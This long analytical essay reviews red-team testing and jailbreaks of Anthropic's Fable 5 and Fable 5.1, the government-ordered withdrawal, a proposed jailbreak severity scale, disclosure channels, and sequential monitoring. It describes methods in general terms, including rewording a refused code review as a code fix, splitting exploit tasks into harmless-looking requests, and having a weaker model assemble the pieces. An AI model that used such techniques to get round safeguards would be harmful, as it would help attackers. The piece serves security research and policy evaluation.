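By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two narrow ones. Both worked on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each needed wording or tools made for its particular task. By that estimate of the hours, an attempt took 36 seconds on average, so most were probably quick variations on a prompt, and few can have been patient efforts to guide a model through a long attack.

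The private competition used Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Its vetting requirements and short duration kept the number of submissions low. Because the task was so difficult, Anthropic then continued the competition as hourly-paid work to keep participants engaged. People who are paid only if they succeed have a reason to leave once success looks unlikely, so a small number of successful submissions can reflect lost interest as well as strong safeguards.

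Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, they also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The public competition's target was similar to Fable 5 but not identical. A probe reads the activations of one model, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data, and the two probes could miss different attacks.

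### What 2,000 failures can show

Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose each submission independently has a chance p of success. The chance that all 2,000 fail is (1 − p)^2000. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

If the true rate were any higher, the competition would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one success. When all n attempts fail and n is large, this upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

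The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero. But if it were 0.15%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Even on the most generous assumptions, then, the private competition couldn't rule out a jailbreak by a persistent attacker. The public competition was much larger, so it gives a much lower bound. Two successes in 100,000 independent attempts would put the rate below about 0.006%, though for a slightly different system.

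The assumption of independence is wrong in both cases. One person makes many of the tries, often as variations on a single idea, and if the classifier catches the idea, all the variations are likely to fail together. Imagine that 40 people made 50 submissions each, and that each person either had a method that would work or didn't. The competition would then amount to 40 observations instead of 2,000, and the bound would be

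1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

That is a bound on the share of people who could succeed. If 1,000 similar people attacked the released model, as many as 72 might get past its safeguards. The number 40 is invented because Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants, and the bound depends heavily on it.

Attackers also learn, so their chance of success can rise during a test. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, nobody won in the first five days. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, an upper bound on the chance of success calculated at that point would have been about 0.001% per chat. Four people then won in the last two days.

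A bound of this kind applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, with the same tools, so it does not cover a specialist with API access and weeks to work.

### Copied jailbreaks and new ones

An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name tested Fable 5 on single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreaks. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested.

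UK AISI attacked the same launch safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its team combined manual and automated methods and worked with cybersecurity experts. The partner's test was static, so its result of zero is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) likewise found, across 7,826 harmful requests, that adaptive attacks produced most of the successes and static disguises almost none.

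With about two more days of work, UK AISI extended its jailbreak to tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to do new work to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. The safeguards could be weaker or stronger than the times suggest. A team with the right tools ready might have needed less than two days, and the unfinished attack might never have worked reliably.

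### What the specialist firms found

10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established jailbreak techniques to try to make the protected Opus 4.8 produce ransomware, but failed. It reported that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together. This may explain why UK AISI found single questions easier to get past the safeguards than whole tasks, since a single question contains fewer pieces. ALICE, another red-teaming firm, found that borderline dual-use requests were blocked inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

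Trajectory Labs got further, using a custom program and repeated attempts to make the protected Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in Firefox, a task from Anthropic's own evaluations. It developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, as SC Media reported, but then spent five days adapting it to the launch configuration, so the launch safeguards delayed the attack without stopping it. The firm also broke the safeguards on several simpler tasks, with methods that didn't work on others. It spent roughly another five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published technique, which got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks but produced no universal jailbreak.

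The Firefox exploit is probably the most serious result in the card. Opus 4.8 seldom produced a full exploit in Anthropic's own Firefox test, so some of the effort may have gone into getting a weaker model to write one. Fable 5's underlying model succeeded about ten times as often. If the same method got past Fable 5's classifiers, the attacker would have a model much better at writing exploits, and Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone tried. At launch the company wrote that on complex, realistic tasks it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system". The Firefox result is consistent with that statement only because Trajectory Labs had attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

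Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's goal depends on the task. UK AISI got past them within hours on single questions. It did not get past them on complete long tasks, but its test was shorter than the several days Anthropic had in mind. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an attack it already had. Anthropic's description of breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" fits long tasks much better than single questions.

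UK AISI was still working on its attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw the model until July. Anthropic had written in 2025 that sustained work with government testers uncovers more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless declined to let UK AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release.

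## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it, because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using it. This was the US government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order followed a report of a jailbreak by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak had unlocked anything dangerous, and the industry had no agreed way to settle the question.

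### From launch to withdrawal

The first public claim of a jailbreak came within two days of the launch on 9 June 2026, when a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator wrote on X that he had got past Fable 5's restrictions by using several AI agents together. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that he had broken its safety systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company found that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but he had not got past the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

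That reply used a narrower definition of a jailbreak than Anthropic's system cards, which count any deliberate way around a safeguard. Trained refusals are a safeguard, so by the system cards' definition Pliny jailbroke Fable 5 wherever Fable 5 itself wrote the answers, though apparently without getting anything dangerous. Bruce Schneier (2026) was harsher, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed almost at once.

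Amazon's researchers had meanwhile found another way to jailbreak the model, and their report reached US officials. The officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak it, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted.

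The directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

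Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop new releases across the industry. The government hadn't applied that standard before. CNAS notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and no export controls followed.

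Critics thought Anthropic had been too slow to act. CNAS says the Commerce Department issued its order when the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. An Axios article quoted by Willison suggests officials also felt dismissed. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so any delay was short, and at launch Anthropic had promised rapid updates for universal jailbreaks. But the company also thought the finding was minor, which would have given it little reason to hurry.

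### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and described the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

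A script that tests a security fix often has to trigger the original flaw, so it can look much like a demonstration exploit. This may explain why people described the finding so differently. Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work, while people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use such programs to understand flaws, but attackers can build on them.

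Anthropic's own account also changed. On 12 June, it mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit one. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Anthropic considered too weak to need its weapons classifiers.

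This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. The test code contained catalogued flaws and planted ones, and if weaker models could find all of them, the experiment couldn't show whether Fable 5 was capable of more. The same rewording might have got more from Fable 5 if applied to software with harder, undiscovered flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest model. That is true of the reported results, but Anthropic doesn't describe any test on harder code.

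Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, the other signatories hadn't read the report, so the letter reflects their experience of AI models in general. Their argument also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that the underlying network finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If that claim is right, the government had reason to worry about a jailbreak that gave access to those abilities, even though this one apparently didn't.

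Anthropic called the method a bypass of a restriction that it had deliberately made too broad. Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail at all. In her view, finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and no developer could block it without making the model worse at defensive work.

### The conditions for Fable 5's return

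*White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that officials at first wanted Fable 5 to be impossible to jailbreak before its return. No developer could meet that demand. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that same month that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how long someone would need to find a successful attack, and Anthropic's defence depends on making that search slow and expensive.

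On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

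Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

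Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms support her prediction. In July, she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails". The Resilient Cyber article describes a similar experience. When its writer asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier stopped the request and passed it to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the directive, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it restricted the model. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's announcement.

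### The safety margin

Fable 5 refused to review the code because its cyber safeguards have a wide safety margin. Anthropic places cybersecurity requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, in between. A classifier that started blocking exactly where harm became likely would let some harmful requests through by mistake. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary towards the harmless end, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass.

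A simple calculation shows why a developer might accept many false alarms. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering costs pH on average and blocking costs (1 − p)C, so blocking is the better choice when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as a needless block, the developer should block any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and most of the additional blocks will affect people with legitimate requests. A harmful answer from a more capable model can do more damage, which justifies a lower threshold.

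The margin also gives the classifier room for error under attack. Anthropic divides non-universal jailbreaks into two kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the answer falls within the margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it, so it is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that Anthropic considers dangerous, but the severity is usually low to moderate because the behaviour is so narrow.

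Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in the minor group, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. UK AISI's pre-launch attack doesn't fit easily in that group, because it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row.

A wide margin also creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks. Getting a model to review code, for example, is a jailbreak only if the model would otherwise refuse. Counting jailbreaks would therefore make a cautious developer look worse than a permissive one, even if users of both models got the same answers.

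### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which grades jailbreaks by their consequences. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and converts the total into a level.

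| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or other models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
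| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The first and third axes measure different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and falls if the model produces so many wrong answers that only an expert could pick out the useful ones. Ease of weaponisation concerns the skill with language models needed by an attacker who already has the technique.

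Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores on a scale of this kind amounts to multiplying the underlying factors. If g, b, w and d are the four scores and each point multiplies severity by k, then

severity ∝ k^(g + b + w + d) = k^g × k^b × k^w × k^d

But a score of zero multiplies the result by k^0, which is 1, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total if it were broad, easy and public. The draft prevents this with a separate rule that ends the scoring and assigns CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of both extremes. A harmless database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that disables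 safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4.

Assessors can raise the level calculated from the scores but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the technique became more dangerous when combined with another.

### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would therefore have had a large capability gain, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would have zero gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the assessor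 would stop at CJS-0.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding gets CJS-0. Weaker models reproduced every reported result, so the capability gain was zero and the other scores don't affect the rating.

Breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability would matter if someone showed that the technique also worked on flaws other models can't find. Its breadth score would be above zero because it worked on several vulnerabilities, although the researchers got an exploit demonstration for only one. The rewording took little skill with language models, which would raise the score for ease of weaponisation, but the manual steps afterwards would lower it. Discoverability was probably low while only Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the method, but it rose sharply once Moussouris and others described it publicly on 15 June.

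The rule about zero gain therefore makes the result depend heavily on whether an assessor scores the finding's capability gain at zero or above. With even the lowest score above zero, the other three axes count in full and the result could rise by more than one level. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was any capability gain. They could have used the scale to decide what to test, but they would still have needed someone both sides trusted to run the test on harder code.

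### Objections to the scale

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that organisations came to rely too heavily on CVSS scores when deciding which flaws to fix first. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique might be harmless in a customer service chatbot and disastrous in an agent with access to a company's servers.

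The new scale partly avoids this problem, since two of its axes estimate how soon a jailbreak could lead to real attacks. Anthropic also says it would begin emergency measures immediately for a severe jailbreak that attackers were already using against targets such as power grids or banks. The objection about context still holds, but only the business that deploys a model knows what the model can access. Resilient Cyber expects most businesses won't do the extra work of adjusting the scores, just as most didn't with CVSS.

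Capability gain is measured against a baseline of what other available models will do, so weak safeguards at one company lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at all the others. If several developers released equally capable models with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the best-protected one could score zero. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because a fix achieves little if attackers can use another model. But the scale could mislead a regulator who used it to judge whether the industry as a whole was safe enough, because scores would fall as general protection got worse.

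Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers have an incentive to score severity too low, because they advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. The floor rule stops a developer from overriding an inconvenient total but does not stop it from scoring one of the axes too low.

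CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge it on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these resemble Anthropic's. The exception is depth, which records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This axis would have captured the main result of UK AISI's tests, that single answers were much easier to get than complete attacks.

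Government assessors could have biases too. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some export restrictions on AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about its motives for the directive. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article acknowledges that its author is a founding member of that project, whose founders also include representatives of Anthropic and the National Security Agency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

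### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and at launch it covered only Fable 5.

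Anthropic's paid programme for universal jailbreaks, by contrast, requires researchers to apply. Those accepted get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must sign an agreement not to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Because they consider biological and chemical weapons no less dangerous than cyberattacks, they attribute the more open terms for cyber to the pressure that followed the directive.

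They also argue that a researcher who won't sign has no safe way to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. For biology, at least, that seems too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty page excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. These channels don't guarantee a reply, however. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a researcher who had documented several ways past Anthropic's safeguards in July with colleagues from CERT, a long-established centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The researcher says Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its mistakes.

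Other developers accept less, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey in August:

| Developer | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, from accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | No jailbreaks in its disclosure programme; users can flag an answer in the product or file a legal complaint |
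| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No jailbreaks in its bounty programme; an email address for reports about the model |
| Meta | No jailbreaks in its disclosure programme |

Google says a disclosure programme isn't the right tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. When they tried Google's buttons, they could report a single bad answer but found no way to describe a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

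Companies may stay silent partly for legal reasons. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which a victim could later use to show negligence. Strict secrecy agreements also have a drawback, because researchers who refuse to sign them may publish their methods before the developer has a fix, or report nothing.

In July 2026, Pliny said that he had a universal technique and was withholding it. Outsiders can't verify this without seeing the technique. If the claim is true, secrecy would lower the technique's score for discoverability but not for breadth. It would also keep developers from training a classifier on the technique, so anyone who found it independently could use it until developers noticed.

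## Claude Fable 5.1 and harmful tasks split into permitted requests

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, will look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5 refused to do this for Amazon's researchers in June, so the request at the centre of that dispute no longer needs a jailbreak. The change helps programmers check their own work, but it also gives attackers more permitted requests to combine. Attackers can often divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, and a safeguard that judges one request at a time may let every part through.

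### What outside testers got from Fable 5.1

Before Fable 5's launch, the firm Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8 and got a Firefox exploit past similar safeguards. For Fable 5.1, it attacked the new model itself, spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Anthropic reports that the firm never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.

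The firm did report 11 candidate breaks, spread over four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and sorted them as follows:

| What happened | Candidate breaks |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 found and fixed a vulnerability, which the policy permits | 1 |
| Testers split the task but got no working exploit | 6 |
| Testers split the task, and a weaker model assembled an exploit from Fable 5.1's answers | 3 |
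| Testers split the task, and Fable 5.1 and a weaker model each wrote parts of the exploit | 1 |

In the ten split tasks, the testers asked Fable 5.1 for things that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes, explanations of a type of flaw and small utilities. They did not reveal the target or the overall aim. When the testers did state the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

The last case in the table involved Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw that Anthropic also uses to illustrate its severity scale. Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components as ordinary programming jobs in separate conversations, and ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the component that aimed the attack at the target. Fable 5.1 did more here than supply background knowledge, although it still hadn't seen the purpose of the work.

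Anthropic doesn't regard any of the 11 as a serious failure. It points out that each successful approach worked on only one task, took a lot of manual effort and relied on the second model for "the critical weaponization steps". It also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

Whether the four successes count as jailbreaks depends on whether one judges the individual requests or the whole chain. Every request complied with Anthropic's policy, so the classifiers worked as designed. But Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak includes chains of several models, and each of these chains produced an exploit that Fable 5.1 would have refused to write if asked directly. The breadth of the successes is equally hard to judge, because each division of a task was narrow but the idea of dividing tasks is public and applies to many tasks.

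10a Labs ran more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. If the firm judged the answers one at a time, its test would have missed most harmful tasks that were split into permitted requests. Trajectory Labs could find them because its testers had to produce a working exploit and could use any method to do so.

Gray Swan ran Shade, its automated attacker, on two sets of tasks it had written independently. One set had 24 scenarios, each with a single code file containing a known vulnerability. Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic's current policy permits such inputs, although they resemble the "proofs of concept" that worried Amazon in June.

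In the other set, Shade tried to get information in conversation on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Even if the queries were independent, zero successes on 100 harmful queries would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The result is still good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists direct questions, but not that it withholds every piece of an answer.

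### How harmless answers add up

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described this kind of attack in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They considered an attacker with a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that accepts them but isn't capable enough to do the whole task. Each model is fairly safe alone, but the attacker can give the difficult, harmless-looking parts to the strong model and the easy, openly harmful parts to the weak one.

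The researchers tried this with either a person or the weak model dividing the task. When the weak model divided it, it wrote harmless questions, sent them to the strong model and used the answers to attempt the original task. Combining the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than using either model alone. Training the strong model to refuse more reliably wouldn't have helped, because it never received a harmful request.

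How much the strong model adds depends on where the difficulty lies. Suppose an exploit has four easy parts and one hard part, and a weak model completes each easy part 90% of the time and the hard part 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole exploit alone is

0.9^4 × 0.05 = 3.3%

If the hard part looks harmless, the attacker can give it to a strong model that completes it 95% of the time. The chance rises to

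0.9^4 × 0.95 = 62%

But if the hard part is openly malicious, the strong model will refuse it. Even if the model completed all four easy parts perfectly, the attacker's chance of success would be only 5%. A policy that permits easy parts and blocks hard ones can therefore be effective even though it gives attackers some help.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, analysed the same problem in terms of information. Let A be the forbidden answer and Y₁ to Yₙ the model's replies. The total information that the replies reveal about A is

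I(A; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = Σ I(A; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term on the right is what one reply adds for someone who already has the earlier ones. A classifier that processes only a single reply can't estimate this, because its input doesn't include what the attacker has already collected. A reply can add far more to the earlier ones than it reveals alone. For example, a cryptographer can split a secret into two strings of digits that each reveal nothing but together give the whole secret, though few real tasks divide so cleanly.

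Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence that limits this total leakage also makes the model less useful. The pieces of a harmful answer are often good answers to other people's questions, so withholding them means refusing those people too. Anthropic faces the same trade-off with source code.

### Whether a weaker model would have done as well

Anthropic's argument that weaker models could produce comparable results is plausible for these tasks. The vulnerabilities were already public, and a weaker model's training data probably includes many accounts of how to exploit one as famous as Log4Shell. The testers also needed to know a lot about an exploit before they could divide it into harmless pieces. An amateur would struggle to do that, though Jones and colleagues showed that a program could do some of the dividing.

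Splitting a task also loses much of the advantage of using a strong model. Mythos 5.1, which is the same network as Fable 5.1, wrote working Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 runs with its safeguards off, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. In that test the model has to survey a set of crashes, choose a promising one and develop it into an exploit. Someone who sends only small, disconnected requests must survey the crashes and choose one themselves, or leave that work to the weaker model.

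But Anthropic states its argument as an expectation and gives no result for the weaker model working alone. After the Amazon report, the company ran the same tasks on several weaker models, which gave its claim much better support. An equivalent test here would give the same testers the same number of hours without Fable 5.1. With successes on at most four tasks, even that comparison would reveal a difference only if it were large.

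A step can be critical to an attack and still be easy, so the word "critical" doesn't settle the question either. If the weaker model only had to point a finished tool at a target, the sessions would fit the pattern that Jones and colleagues warned about. If it had to solve the main technical problem, Fable 5.1 contributed little. The Log4Shell session looks more like the first case, but the flaw is so well documented that neither part may have been hard.

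In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the argument that a weaker model would do as well, using harder questions that leading models consistently refused and weaker open-weight models couldn't answer. Splitting these into harmless-looking questions still helped an attacker. So even if a weaker model would do as well on a particular exploit, it may not on split tasks in general.

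Anthropic also repeats for Fable 5.1 its earlier claim that the model gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. This claim has the same gap because it rests on capability tests that use open requests for exploits, which set off the classifiers. The requests in the split tasks were permitted and Fable 5.1 answered them itself, so its extra ability was available for each piece.

### Detecting a split task across conversations

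The obvious response is to judge a series of requests together. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) added a separate model, the monitor, that reassessed the whole sequence after each new request. A small, carefully instructed monitor detected most of the attacks and still worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated requests. Brown and colleagues also recommended "stateful" defences, which keep a record of each user's past requests.

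A simple calculation shows why the record matters. Suppose one user in 100,000 is assembling an exploit, and each of that user's requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are independent, then after n of them

odds of an attack = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.5^n

After 30 requests, the odds that the user is an attacker are about 1.9 to 1, or a 66% chance. If the attacker splits the same 30 requests evenly among five accounts, each account makes only six, and the chance that any given one belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 9,000. No sensible threshold would flag that, so the developer would have to work out that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

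In practice the signal is weaker, because a security engineer who repairs software all day makes many of the same requests as an attacker, and suspicion would build just as quickly. More computing power won't solve that problem. Knowing who the engineer is would help, which is one argument for vetted access.

UK AISI advised developers in 2026 to look for patterns across traffic, which requires them to keep records, such as the business conversations that Anthropic stores for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and warns businesses that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now close together. The order concerns access to models before release, so its connection to stored conversations is loose, but a cautious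 business may still object to the storage.

No developer can see the whole of an attack like the ones Trajectory Labs carried out, because the malicious step happens in a second model, which may belong to another company or run on the attacker's own computer. Anthropic's records would contain only the harmless requests. Companies could compare suspicious accounts with each other, but they would have no records of a model run on the attacker's computer.

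### Harmful requests flagged and harmless ones blocked

Anthropic measures the coverage of its cyber classifiers as recall:

recall = harmful examples flagged ÷ all harmful examples

The examples come from the categories Anthropic wants to block for ordinary users, which are prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work that helps attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged every example. Harmful tasks split into permitted requests could still get through, because the test counts only harmful examples and a permitted request isn't one, whatever the user plans to do with the answer. A test with a perfect score also can't show whether the next set of classifiers is better.

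Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable programs made from that code. This is because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

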